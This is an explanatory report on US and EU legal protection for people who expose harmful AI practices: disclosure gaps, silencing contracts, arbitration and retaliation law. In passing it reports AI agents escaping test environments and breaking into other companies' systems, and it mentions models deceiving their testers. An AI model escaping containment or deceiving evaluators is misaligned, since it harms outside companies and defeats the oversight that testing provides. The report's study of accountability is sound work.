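# Legal protection for people who expose harmful AI practices

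## Who reveals AI risks, and what can be done to them

A whistleblower is a person who learns of wrongdoing or danger through work and reports it to someone able to act, or to the public. In the AI industry, the report might concern a model that deceived its testers, a safety check that a company skipped, or a published claim about risk that staff know to be wrong. No single body of law protects everyone who makes such a report. Company staff rely mainly on employment law, whose protections vary by country and, in the United States, by state. Whistleblower law mostly does not cover journalists and outside researchers, who have to rely on other rules, such as those on defamation, computer crime and confidential sources.

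### Why overseers depend on insiders

Most of what the public knows about a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable AI models) comes from the developer itself, especially when it uses models internally without releasing them. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, compared how the EU's AI Act, two state laws in California and New York, and a proposed federal act deal with such models. Internal models don't generate the user complaints, press coverage and tests by rivals that released products do, so a regulator cannot tell independently which models exist, what they can do or how staff use them. The two state laws require quarterly summaries of the risks of internal use, but without the underlying test data, and give the regulator no way to check them. The federal bill would let officials demand code and model weights, but only if they already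 knew which company to ask. Kwon and Casper concluded that under this bill a company could run a powerful internal model in breach of its duties for years, and that only a whistleblower or an eventual release would reveal it.

A general duty to disclose would help, but Merken and Scarcella (2026), in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, found no broad legal requirement in the United States for developers to tell the public about dangerous model behaviour that has not yet caused concrete harm. Even members of Congress have had to ask developers for information. In August 2026, 51 House Democrats signed letters pressing OpenAI and Anthropic to explain how their AI agents had escaped test environments and broken into other companies' systems, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic*.

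AI developers voluntarily disclose less than the volume of their publications suggests. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on how much they disclose. The average was about 40 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier, though the size of the fall is uncertain because the questions changed and companies were added between the two editions. Developers publish many test results, but often with too little detail about the method for anyone to repeat the test, and only some let outsiders test a model before release.

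Those outsiders are evaluators, organisations that a developer allows to test its models or inspect its safety practices. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, is one of the best placed, and its recent work gives some idea of how much stays hidden. In May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed part of a risk report by Anthropic, the maker of Claude, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic published its next report in August. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. METR had read a private version of the report. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic estimated in the public version that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor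 of two, but acknowledged in the private one that the true figure might well be higher than two.

METR also published its own findings on that speed-up, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from the report, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company's reason was that the material could help other developers go faster. Even if that reason is sound, readers have no way to check METR's conclusion.

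Access of this kind also depends on the companies' consent. In the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), four companies shared internal models and confidential information, and any of them could have withdrawn without the public knowing. METR acknowledged that its need for good working relationships affected how hard it pushed back on redactions.

Outsiders sometimes find problems themselves. Merken and Scarcella note that outside researchers identified further incidents allegedly involving OpenAI-linked agents after the company had admitted to the first. But outsiders cannot find a test result that never leaves the company's servers. Ganz and Koch (2026), in *AI Whistleblowing Law*, argue that employees are much better able than regulators to detect AI risks, because the technology changes quickly and few people outside the companies understand it. They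 cite Katyal's *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), which reports that whistleblowers uncover 40% of fraud in other industries, compared with 16.5% for internal audits. Fraud is an imperfect guide because it is a familiar offence that leaves a trail in the accounts, while a dangerous test result may fit no legal category and leave no record outside the team that ran the test.

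### The people, and where they can take what they know

Current staff know the most and have the most to lose. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. It argued that, without effective government oversight, people like them were among the few who could hold the companies to account. Five of the signatories still worked at one of the companies, and four of those five withheld their names.

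Former staff have no job to lose, though they may still hold shares and remain bound by agreements they signed. Contractors may see the same test logs as employees, but a law written for "employees" may not cover them. The range of people a law covers is called its *personal scope*, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) identifies whether to extend it to contractors as a central open question. The same report notes that existing protections are generally stronger for public employees than for private ones, which matters because private companies build most of the models.

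Evaluators work under an agreement with the developer and can lose their access if the relationship ends. Independent researchers have no such agreement and test released products from outside, often through an ordinary customer account whose terms of service may forbid the testing. Journalists publish information they receive from all of these people, while campaigners use it to press for new rules or to oppose a company's plans. Journalists and campaigners can become targets even if they have seen nothing first-hand, because a company may want to know who has been talking to them.

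Information can go to four kinds of recipient:

- a manager, or the company's board;
- a receiving authority, meaning a public body to which the law allows such reports;
- an evaluator or another independent organisation with the expertise to judge the evidence;
- a reporter, or the public directly.

The choice of recipient matters legally because many statutes protect reports only if they go to certain recipients. The signatories of the 2024 letter proposed that staff first use an anonymous process for reaching the board, regulators and an independent organisation, if an adequate one exists. If none exists, the signatories said, staff should remain free to go to the public.

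Going public can attract attention. In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon announced that he was leaving Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of racing ahead irresponsibly. Within days, lawmakers from both parties called for new rules (Reuters, *‘AI could kill all humans’*, 2026). The Speaker of the New York City Council then asked him to testify at a hearing (The Straits Times, *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing*, 2026). However, handing over a test result usually reveals a company secret, which a warning about the industry's direction need not do.

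### The pressures, and the law that answers each

| Pressure | Who mainly faces it | Branch of law that answers it |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissal, demotion or threats | Current staff, some contractors | Employment law, above all whistleblower statutes |
| Loss of shares | Current and former staff | Contract law, and the compensation rules in whistleblower statutes |
| Loss of a work visa | Foreign staff | Immigration law, and court orders that preserve the job |
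| A claim for breaking a promise of silence | Staff, contractors, evaluators | Contract law, and the statutes that limit such promises |
| A trade-secret claim | Anyone who holds company documents | Trade-secret law and its exceptions for reporting wrongdoing |
| A defamation suit | Anyone who speaks in public | Defamation law, and anti-SLAPP laws that let courts dismiss abusive suits early |
| A subpoena | Journalists, campaigners, evaluators | Court procedure, and the rules that shield confidential sources |
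| A closed account or a computer-crime complaint | Independent researchers | Contract and computer-crime law, and safe harbours: promises not to punish good-faith research within stated rules |

**Dismissal.** American jobs are, by default, *at-will employment*, which means either the employer or the worker can end the job at any time, and the employer doesn't need a good reason. An engineer who is fired has no legal claim merely because the decision was unfair. They have to argue that a statute or court ruling forbids the particular reason they were fired. Most European countries instead require the employer to have an acceptable reason.

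Whistleblower statutes add to the reasons for which an employer may not punish a worker. Each statute defines a *protected disclosure* by what the worker may report, to whom, and with what degree of belief. *Retaliation* is harm that the employer imposes because of such a disclosure. Besides dismissal, Ganz and Koch count punitive transfers, reduced duties, withheld promotions and threats of any of these.

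It is often hard to prove that an employer punished someone because of a disclosure, since employers rarely give that as their reason. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. The company gave an unrelated reason, which she denies. A former engineer at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued in California in June, saying that it had fired him for repeated warnings about its chatbot (*Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings*, Law360). OpenAI and the three safety researchers it fired in October also disagree about the company's motive (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

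**Shares and visas.** Workers dismissed by a frontier developer can lose far more than their salary. Ganz and Koch cite self-reported figures that put median pay for engineers at Anthropic at about $557,000 a year, 44 to 57% of it in equity. Dismissed workers usually lose any shares they have not yet fully earned, and OpenAI's exit agreements put even earned shares at risk until the press exposed the practice in 2024. Foreign staff whose visas depend on their employer may also lose the right to stay in the country, which makes it harder to pursue a claim there.

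**Agreements to stay silent.** A *confidentiality agreement*, or NDA, is a contract that forbids sharing a company's non-public information. A *non-disparagement clause* forbids criticizing the company, even when the criticism is true and based on public facts. If someone breaks either, the company can sue for money or for a court order to stop them. The 2024 letter's signatories complained that broad agreements left them free to raise concerns only with "the very companies that may be failing to address these issues".

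**Trade secrets.** Information is a trade secret if it is valuable because competitors do not know it and its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Even a person who never signed anything can face a claim for acquiring or passing on a secret that they knew someone had leaked improperly. Training methods are a clear example of a trade secret, but test results are a harder case because a record that proves a danger may also show rivals how the model works. Anthropic gave this kind of reason for redacting evidence about risk, saying the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

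**Lawsuits and subpoenas against critics.** Defamation law lets a person or company sue over a false statement of fact that damages their reputation. A *SLAPP*, or strategic lawsuit against public participation, uses defamation or another claim to burden a critic with legal costs and delay. A company may file one without expecting to win, because a small nonprofit or freelance reporter may give up long before trial. Anti-SLAPP laws try to counter this by letting the court dismiss a weak case early and, usually, by making the claimant pay the defendant's legal fees. A subpoena is a legal order to hand over documents or give evidence. The recipient need not be accused of anything, and the subpoena can arise from a lawsuit between other parties. The danger for a journalist is that the documents could identify a source.

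### One engineer, two versions

These laws are easiest to compare through a single example. An engineer at a frontier developer learns that a new model behaved dangerously in testing. The engineer has signed a confidentiality agreement and believes the model could seriously harm people outside the company.

In **version A**, the company's published safety report conceals the result, which some laws forbid. The US Federal Trade Commission, for example, can pursue companies for deceptive practices, and Merken and Scarcella note that this could include a developer that misrepresents the safety of its systems by hiding known dangers. The engineer can point to the misleading report and a rule against it.

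In **version B**, the company has told no lie and broken no clear rule, but the danger is just as real. This is ordinary under current US law. Merken and Scarcella report that a developer that discovers alarming behaviour in testing may have no clear obligation to disclose it if there is no data breach, effect on investors, consumer harm or special rule for the sector. Sayidali and colleagues describe a close parallel from July 2026, when an OpenAI model escaped from a cybersecurity test and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They ask readers to imagine an employee who had seen the risk beforehand and told a government body.

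A law's *material scope*, meaning what a person may report under it, separates the two versions. Some whistleblower laws cover only reports of lawbreaking. Others also cover reports of a *substantial and specific danger* to public health or safety, even if no one has broken a rule.

The engineer may also be mistaken in either version. Evidence about advanced models is often ambiguous, and METR wrote that much of the material Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations. Many statutes therefore require only a *reasonable belief*, which means they protect a mistaken report if a person with similar knowledge could have believed it.

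An engineer can tell a manager, which keeps the information inside the company but relies on people who may already know and have chosen to say nothing. A public authority may have the power to demand answers, though perhaps not the staff to understand them. An evaluator could understand the evidence immediately, but its access depends on the developer's goodwill. A reporter can make the danger public by the next morning, but the engineer then can't control what happens to the information.

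## Contracts that keep AI company staff silent, and their legal limits

Before choosing any of these recipients, the engineer has to consider the contracts they have already signed. Staff at AI companies usually sign a confidentiality agreement when they join. Some make further promises when they leave, in exchange for severance pay or, at OpenAI until 2024, the right to keep shares they had already earned. US law overrides such promises mainly when someone reports suspected lawbreaking to the government. It offers much less protection to someone who wants to warn the public, or who has found a danger that no law forbids.

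### What OpenAI asked departing staff to sign

A confidentiality agreement typically outlasts the job and covers far more than trade secrets. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, refused to sign the company's exit agreement. He said the documents he had signed when he joined still restricted him, according to Neowin's *OpenAI reportedly threatened ex-employees of their vested equity if they criticize publicly*.

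The exit agreement added a non-disparagement clause. The journalist Kelsey Piper, quoted by the blogger Willison, found that it forbade former staff to criticize OpenAI for the rest of their lives. A former safety researcher could have broken it just by agreeing with a newspaper's criticism of the company.

Even acknowledging that the agreement existed was a breach. Departing staff therefore could not openly compare terms, and a reporter or senator who heard no criticism from a former employee could not know that the employee had promised to say nothing.

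OpenAI's power over departing employees came from their shares. Shares *vest*, or become fully earned, after an employee has worked for a set period, and staff tend to think of vested shares as permanently theirs. OpenAI's separation letter gave departing employees 60 days to sign a release if they wanted to keep their vested shares. The founding documents of the company that held the equity also let OpenAI cut a dismissed employee's vested holdings to zero at its sole discretion and choose which former staff could take part in share sales.

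The power over sales mattered because OpenAI's shares did not trade on a stock exchange. Staff who wanted cash usually had to wait for a *tender offer*, a sale organized by the company. When one former employee declined to sign and hired a lawyer, OpenAI changed its approach and warned him that he would be ineligible for future tender offers. In such a case, the company can truthfully say that it took no shares away, but their owner may never be able to turn them into cash.

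OpenAI also gave people little time to decide. In two cases the exit documents expired after seven days, and when one employee asked for another week, a representative insisted on the deadline.

The arrangement was open to legal challenge because a contract normally requires each side to give something of value, and OpenAI was offering departing employees only what they had already earned. The company could have argued that its founding documents made the shares conditional from the start. OpenAI backed down before any court ruled on the question.

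Kokotajlo could not have counted on that when he turned down the lifelong clause, and he did not know whether he would keep any of his equity. Sayidali and colleagues put its value at nearly $2 million, while Gantt, a student at Harvard Law School, puts it at about $1.7 million.

### The retreat, the open letter and the complaint to the SEC

After the news site Vox reported the terms in May 2024, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologized. He said that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. Leaked documents then cast doubt on his claim that he had not known. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* reported that Altman and other senior executives had signed papers containing the equity terms. Altman's signature was on the holding company's documents from April 2023.

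OpenAI dropped non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and told former staff it would not cancel their vested shares. It also released them from existing non-disparagement promises, unless the company had also agreed not to criticize them. It did not commit at the time to letting critics take part in share sales, though a spokesperson said former staff had historically been eligible to sell at the same price wherever they worked.

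The retreat did not change the law. Bullock and Arnold (2025) point out in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* that any frontier developer remained free to propose similar terms.

That June, Kokotajlo signed *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which called on AI companies to make voluntary commitments. The AI scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed it. The first demand, aimed at terms like OpenAI's, was that companies neither make nor enforce agreements against criticism about risk, and not use vested shares to punish critics. The signatories also wanted an anonymous reporting process and a culture in which staff could raise concerns openly, including with the public, as long as trade secrets stayed protected. Their most contentious demand was that companies not retaliate against staff who published confidential information about risks after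 other processes had failed.

A separate group tried to use existing law. In July 2024, a lawyer for one or more anonymous whistleblowers wrote to the chair of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices the sale of shares and other investments. KKC's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024), a press release from the lawyer's firm, lists four alleged violations in OpenAI's agreements:

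- non-disparagement clauses with no exception for reports to the SEC;
- a requirement to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities;
- a duty to keep the agreements secret, even though the agreements themselves broke securities law;
- a waiver of the rewards that Congress created for people who report violations.

The lawyer asked the SEC to inspect every OpenAI contract with a confidentiality clause, fine the company for the improper ones, and make it tell current and former staff about their right to report. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, said OpenAI's practices appeared to have a "chilling effect" on whistleblowers, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. In a letter to Altman that August, Grassley (2024) asked whether the company had rewritten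 the agreements, how many employees had sought permission since 2023 to give information to federal authorities, and whether OpenAI had let them. A year after the complaint, the SEC had announced no action against OpenAI over its agreements.

### What federal law removes from these contracts

The complaint relied on SEC Rule 21F-17, which prohibits companies from impeding anyone who wants to tell the agency about possible securities violations (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Stifled Whistleblower Reports to SEC, Letter Warns*, 2024). The rule's text includes the example of enforcing, or threatening to enforce, a confidentiality agreement against such a report.

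The rule also covers privately held companies. In September 2023, the SEC fined the energy company Monolith Resources $225,000 because its separation agreements let staff file complaints with the agency but made them give up any reward. Losing the reward is a serious deterrent, since the SEC had paid whistleblowers more than $2.2 billion by mid-2025, according to Bullock and Arnold. The SEC does not have to show that anyone stayed silent. In its first case under the rule, in 2015, it fined the engineering company KBR $130,000 over the wording of a confidentiality statement, without finding that KBR had ever used the statement to stop a report.

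However, the rule protects only reports that go to the SEC and concern securities law, which would include a company lying to investors about its product's safety. It does not protect an engineer who takes the same evidence to a newspaper, or who reports a danger that has no connection with investors.

Trade-secret law has its own exception, which Congress added in 2016 as section 1833(b) of title 18 of the US Code. It makes people immune from federal and state trade-secret claims if they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity also covers documents filed in court under seal. An employer is supposed to mention the immunity in any confidentiality agreement with a worker. One that doesn't can still sue the worker under the federal statute, but cannot recover punitive damages or legal fees.

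This immunity covers reports to more agencies than the SEC rule does, because the suspected violation can be of any law. But it does not cover disclosures to the press or a private evaluator, or excuse breaking into files the worker had no right to open. Its text refers only to trade-secret law, so a company may still try to sue for breach of contract.

The immunity also does not guarantee a quick end to a lawsuit. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), an employee had taken company documents and given them to his lawyer. A federal court in Massachusetts refused to dismiss the company's claim because it could not yet tell whether he met the conditions for immunity.

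The Speak Out Act of 2022 stops courts from enforcing confidentiality and non-disparagement clauses that a worker signed before a dispute arose. It applies only to disputes about sexual harassment or sexual assault, so it does not help an engineer worried about a dangerous model.

Federal labour law can help some staff, whether or not they belong to a union, because it protects employees' right to act together over pay and working conditions. In *McLaren Macomb* (2023), the National Labor Relations Board held that an employer can break the law merely by offering a severance agreement whose silence clauses would make workers give up that right. The board's approach changes with its political control. In February 2025, its acting general counsel withdrew guidance based on a broad reading of the ruling, but the ruling remained in force.

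Labour law also excludes supervisors and managers, and it may not cover warnings about a product. In 1953 the Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of television technicians who had handed out leaflets attacking their station's programmes without mentioning their labour dispute. An engineer who calls a model dangerous without connecting the danger to working conditions could be dismissed on the same grounds.

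### California's limits on silence

Several leading AI developers are based in California, so the state's rules cover many of the people most likely to have something to report. Its Silenced No More Act, in force since 2022, restricts employers' use of non-disparagement clauses to stop workers from disclosing unlawful acts in the workplace. Unlike the SEC rule, it allows workers to tell anyone, including reporters.

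The Act defines unlawful acts broadly, to include harassment, discrimination and any other conduct that the worker has reasonable cause to believe is unlawful. But it covers only acts "in the workplace", and the meaning of that phrase remains uncertain. A company could argue that a false safety report is not a workplace matter because it mainly harms customers, investors or the public. Employers may still protect trade secrets and other confidential information that does not involve unlawful acts in the workplace.

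The Act requires employers to give departing workers at least five business days to consult a lawyer about a separation agreement. OpenAI's seven-day deadline would usually have met that standard, which suggests that the requirement does little for someone with millions of dollars at stake.

A separate provision of California's Labor Code bars employers from adopting any rule or policy that prevents staff from reporting suspected lawbreaking to a public agency. Gantt notes that SB 53, the state's 2025 AI law, also bars frontier developers from using rules, policies or contracts to prevent some staff from giving certain warnings of catastrophic danger.

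### Silence by private arbitration

Many employment agreements send disputes to *arbitration*, in which an arbitrator decides the case instead of a judge, normally in closed hearings. Courts can overturn the decision only on narrow grounds, such as bias or the arbitrator exceeding their powers. This makes arbitration useful to a company that wants to silence someone quickly, as Meta did with Sarah Wynn-Williams, its former director of global public policy, over her memoir about Facebook. An AI developer could use the same kind of clauses against an engineer.

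Wynn-Williams (2026) alleges in her complaint against Meta that the company fired her in August 2017 while she was gathering evidence of sexual harassment, then insisted that she sign a severance agreement. Meta told KQED that it had fired her for poor performance and "toxic behavior", and that an investigation had found her allegations misleading and unfounded. The agreement paid her $780,000, according to Law360's *Facebook Whistleblower Fights For Right To Promote Memoir*. In return, she promised not to make "disparaging, critical or otherwise detrimental comments" about Meta, and to settle disputes by arbitration.

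In March 2025 Wynn-Williams published *Careless People*, an account of her years at the company. Meta applied for emergency arbitration a few days before the book appeared. The arbitrator held a hearing without her and ruled for Meta the next day. In her *Motion to Vacate Interim Arbitration Award and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), she says Meta sent notice of the hearing to an email address she had not used for years, then delivered the order to an address she did use and to her home.

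The order barred her and her lawyers from criticizing Meta or promoting the book. Fortune (2025) reported that it would apply while Meta pursued its legal case. It did not stop the publisher, which had signed no agreement with Meta, and the book became a bestseller even though its author could not discuss it.

Meta and Wynn-Williams disagree about what the arbitrator decided. *‘Careless People’ author claims Meta surveilled her for a year* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes a company statement that an arbitrator had "already ruled" that the book broke the agreement. But in the passage of the emergency ruling that KQED quotes, the arbitrator found only that Meta had shown a "likelihood of success", which is a prediction about the final decision.

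The order also complicated her dealings with lawmakers. CNN's Duffy reported her claim that Meta was blocking her from speaking to Congress, though she testified before a Senate subcommittee in April 2025. Her British publisher says Meta barred her from engaging with the UK Parliament (Pan Macmillan, *Careless People author Sarah Wynn Williams sues Meta*).

Meta is seeking $50,000 for each alleged breach, plus any resulting book proceeds. In March 2026 it asked the arbitrator for a further $1,500 per violation, according to PPC Land. She says in her lawsuit that Meta sent representatives to photograph her public appearances. Ortutay reports that Meta even objected to her sitting silently on a panel at a British literary festival, because other panellists were critics of the company.

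Wynn-Williams sued in federal court in California in June 2026. She argues that the order is a *prior restraint*, a ban on speech before anyone has decided whether the speech is unlawful. The First Amendment, which protects speech from the government, rarely allows a court to impose such a ban, and she argues that an arbitrator should have no more power than a court. She also relies on a 2022 federal law that lets people alleging sexual harassment avoid arbitration clauses they signed before the dispute. An engineer with a safety concern could make the same free-speech argument but usually couldn't use the harassment law.

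At a hearing in August 2026, Meta answered that she had agreed to arbitrate when she accepted the money. The arbitrator had issued the emergency order 17 months earlier, without hearing her side.

### The departing engineer, destination by destination

Suppose the engineer in the test case works in California and has just resigned. They have signed a confidentiality agreement, a non-disparagement clause and an arbitration clause. The table shows whether the company could enforce these terms against them if they pass on the test result.

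| Destination | Version A: the published safety report conceals the result | Version B: the company has broken no clear rule |
|---|---|---|
| Manager or board | Very unlikely | Very unlikely |
| Public authority | Mostly not, if the report is confidential | Uncertain, and often possible |
| Evaluator | Probably, unless the developer has authorized the exchange | Yes, with the same exception |
| Reporter or the public | Probably for confidential details, less certainly for criticism | Yes |

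Telling the board reveals nothing to an outsider, so the company would struggle to show a breach or any loss. Protection for a report to a public authority depends on whether the engineer suspects a violation of law. In version A, the engineer might reasonably believe that the misleading report also deceived investors. Rule 21F-17 would then protect a report to the SEC, and the trade-secret immunity would cover a confidential report to the SEC or another agency. The same immunity lets the engineer show the evidence to a lawyer, which is probably the safest first step.

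In version B, neither protection applies, because the engineer has no violation to report. SB 53 might help if the danger were severe enough and the law covered the engineer's job. Otherwise, the engineer would have to persuade an arbitrator or a court that enforcing the contract would be against public policy. Bullock and Arnold think there is some chance that companies would lose such cases, but note that the threat of a lawsuit could still discourage people from speaking out.

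The law treats an evaluator like any other private outsider, so the engineer is safe only if the evaluator's agreement with the developer allows staff to share that kind of information.

Going to a reporter carries the most risk. In version A, the engineer could argue that California law protects their criticism of unlawful conduct, though probably not their release of the test log. In version B, they have no such argument. Without the non-disparagement clause, they could still describe a danger using only public information, so removing that clause would allow a good deal of useful speech.

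### How much secrecy companies need

Companies have good reasons to keep some information confidential. Bullock and Arnold, who support stronger protection, warn that an overly broad law might let disgruntled employees hand technical secrets to competitors. A detailed record of a dangerous test could also help criminals repeat it. Staff may write less frankly about risks if they expect their messages to appear in the press.

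A rule that voids contracts only where they block reports to authorities would leave nearly all of this intact. A regulator does not compete with the developer, and federal officials who disclose trade secrets without permission commit a crime. An agency could still leak the material or lose it to hackers. That risk is a reason to give the agency a secure way to receive reports and enough staff to handle them, but a weak reason to keep it from learning about a serious danger.

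Publishing confidential information is harder to defend, because the company cannot make it secret again once a newspaper has printed it. The 2024 letter's signatories accepted that staff should avoid releasing such information unnecessarily, but they disagreed with the companies about what should happen when nobody with authority will act.

Lifelong bans on criticism need a different justification, since they cover opinions and facts that competitors can already read. A company might say that it pays departing staff to avoid further conflict and that they are free to refuse. This argument is reasonable when the company offers new money, as Meta did, but poor when it offers to let people keep shares they already own.

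Some developers have narrowed their terms since 2024. OpenAI says its standard exit papers no longer include non-disparagement clauses. Anthropic acknowledged in July 2024 that it had used such clauses in some severance agreements, and said it would not enforce them against people raising safety concerns. In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its public safety framework, Anthropic promised that any future non-disparagement clause would let staff raise those concerns and disclose that the clause exists.

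Companies seldom publish their agreements, so outsiders mostly have to rely on such promises. According to Wynn-Williams, Meta also told shareholders in 2022 that it did not enforce non-disparagement clauses to prevent discussion of unlawful workplace conduct. She says she took this to mean that she could speak about the harassment she had experienced. Three years later, Meta used her clause to obtain the order against her. The proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would give staff more security than a company's promise, because any contract that waived the Act's protections would be unenforceable.

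## How a retaliation claim works under general US law

An engineer whose contracts leave them free to speak can still lose their job for speaking. The United States has no single whistleblower statute for private workers, and Congress has usually legislated one subject at a time. One statute, reproduced in OSHA's *Taxpayer First Act (TFA)*, covers workers who report unpaid tax, and another covers railroad workers who report hazards. OSHA, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, is the Labor Department agency that handles complaints under many of these laws. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers serious dangers of any kind, but Sayidali and colleagues point out that it protects only government employees.

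No federal whistleblower statute deals specifically with AI. An engineer therefore has to rely on laws about deceiving investors, or on the general law of the state where they work.

### The steps of a claim

A worker who claims retaliation has to get through roughly the same steps under each statute:

1. The statute covers the worker and the employer.
2. The report concerned a subject within the statute, and the worker reasonably believed it.
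3. The report went to a recipient that the statute allows.
4. The employer knew about the report, or suspected it.
5. The report played a part in the punishment.
6. The employer fails to prove that it would have done the same anyway.
7. The worker suffered a loss that a court can repair with money or an order.
8. The worker filed the claim before the deadline.

A claim can fail at any of these points, however dangerous the model was. Showing that the employer knew about the report is difficult for people who report anonymously. If the company correctly guesses who made the report and fires them, they have to prove what the managers suspected. California's statute helps by also forbidding an employer to punish someone because it believes they have made a report or may make one.

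### Sarbanes-Oxley, and what a stock listing changes

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting fraud brought down the energy company Enron. Section 806, reproduced in full in OSHA's *Sarbanes Oxley Act (SOX)*, protects staff of companies that have registered securities with the SEC or must file reports with it. It now also covers staff of most of their subsidiaries. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) reports that narrow readings of the law led to the dismissal of more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many because the worker's employer was a private subsidiary. Congress added subsidiaries to the text in 2010.

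The section also forbids retaliation by a listed company's contractors. In *Lawson v. FMR* (2014), the Supreme Court held that this protects the contractors' own employees. The plaintiffs worked for private firms that managed Fidelity's mutual funds. The funds were public companies with no staff, so a narrower reading would have protected almost nobody in a position to report fraud against their investors.

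Section 806 covers reports of mail, wire, bank and securities fraud, violations of SEC rules, and violations of federal law on shareholder fraud. It protects reports made to a federal agency, a member or committee of Congress, a supervisor, or someone else in the company with authority to investigate, but not reports made to a journalist.

The worker has 180 days to complain to the Labor Department. If the department has not issued a final decision within another 180 days, the worker can take the case to federal court and ask for a jury. A company cannot use an arbitration clause signed before the dispute to move the retaliation claim from court to a private hearing.

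Anthropic came under section 806 when it went public in November 2026. Its American staff gained the right to bring a federal retaliation claim against the company, and employees of its contractors may have gained it too. American staff at Google DeepMind already had this protection because its parent company, Alphabet, is publicly traded.

Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* (2026) notes that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act may protect AI staff at public companies only if their disclosure implicates securities fraud, shareholder fraud or an SEC rule. For example, if a listed developer tells investors that a model passed a safety test it failed, an engineer who reports this could reasonably believe that the company has misled investors about something important to the value of their shares. Section 806 of the act would probably not help an engineer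 who thinks the company should not release a model that passed, because that is a disagreement with a business decision.

Silence about a danger is harder to classify. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that investors can sue over an omission under the SEC's main rule against misleading statements only if it makes something the company did say misleading. A listed company tells investors far more than a private one does, in its prospectus and regular reports, and has to describe its main risks. Over time, that gives staff more official statements that a hidden test result might contradict.

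Workers may also be protected if they report wire fraud, which includes using electronic communications to cheat customers out of money. The Labor Department's review board ruled in 2011 that a worker who reports wire fraud need not show that shareholders were the victims, though some courts have read section 806 more narrowly. The section might therefore protect a worker who reports that a developer won contracts by lying about a model's safety, even if the developer's investors knew the truth.

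### Dodd-Frank and the order of reporting

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 has a separate retaliation provision with a more generous remedy. A worker can sue directly in federal court, usually within six years, and receives double back pay if the suit succeeds. The provision also applies to private companies, which can commit securities fraud when they raise money from investors.

The Dodd-Frank Act protects whistleblowers from retaliation only if they have reported to the SEC, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018). A property company fired Paul Somers, a vice president, after he told senior management about suspected securities violations. The Court ruled unanimously that Dodd-Frank did not protect him because he had not reported to the SEC, which the act's definition of a whistleblower requires.

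Many people would tell a manager first, and company policies often encourage it. An engineer who does so at a listed company can still use Sarbanes-Oxley if they meet its shorter deadline, but one at a private company may have no federal claim. Reporting to the SEC in writing before the company retaliates preserves the Dodd-Frank claim and may qualify the engineer for a reward. But Dodd-Frank claims have no ban on arbitration like the one in section 806, and federal appeals courts have let employers send them to private arbitrators.

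### California and New York

California's Labor Code section 1102.5 covers a much wider range of lawbreaking. According to the California Legislature's *Protected employee conduct* (2023), employees need reasonable cause to believe that the information they report discloses a violation of a state or federal statute, or of a local, state or federal regulation. They can report it to a government agency, a person with authority over them, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem. The section also protects employees who refuse to take part in illegal activity. Bullock and Arnold called it the most important existing protection for whistleblowers at frontier AI companies, but it does not cover dangers that break no law.

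The section does not apply when an employer acts against an employee for violating the confidentiality of trade secrets, an exception that could matter a great deal to AI staff. The federal immunity for confidential reports to officials would block a trade-secret lawsuit against the engineer, but it does not expressly forbid the company from firing them. An engineer who describes a concealed danger to a regulator is therefore safer than one who also copies the full test log, although the log may be the best evidence.

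California courts also recognize a claim for dismissal that violates public policy. CalChamber, the state's chamber of commerce, tells employers that firing someone for reporting such violations would probably be wrongful even without section 1102.5. The policy must come from existing law. In *Green v. Ralee Engineering* (1998), an inspector said his employer had fired him for objecting to shipments of aircraft parts that had failed inspection. California's Supreme Court let him sue because federal aviation rules supplied the policy. There may be no equivalent rule for an engineer who objects to the release of a dangerous AI model.

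New York law is more helpful to workers when no rule covers the practice they report. Section 740 of its Labor Law, in the New York State Senate's *Retaliatory action by employers; prohibition*, protects a worker who reasonably believes that an employer's activity, policy or practice either breaks the law or poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Until an amendment took effect in 2022, the section generally required a violation that also created such a danger, as the older text on Justia shows.

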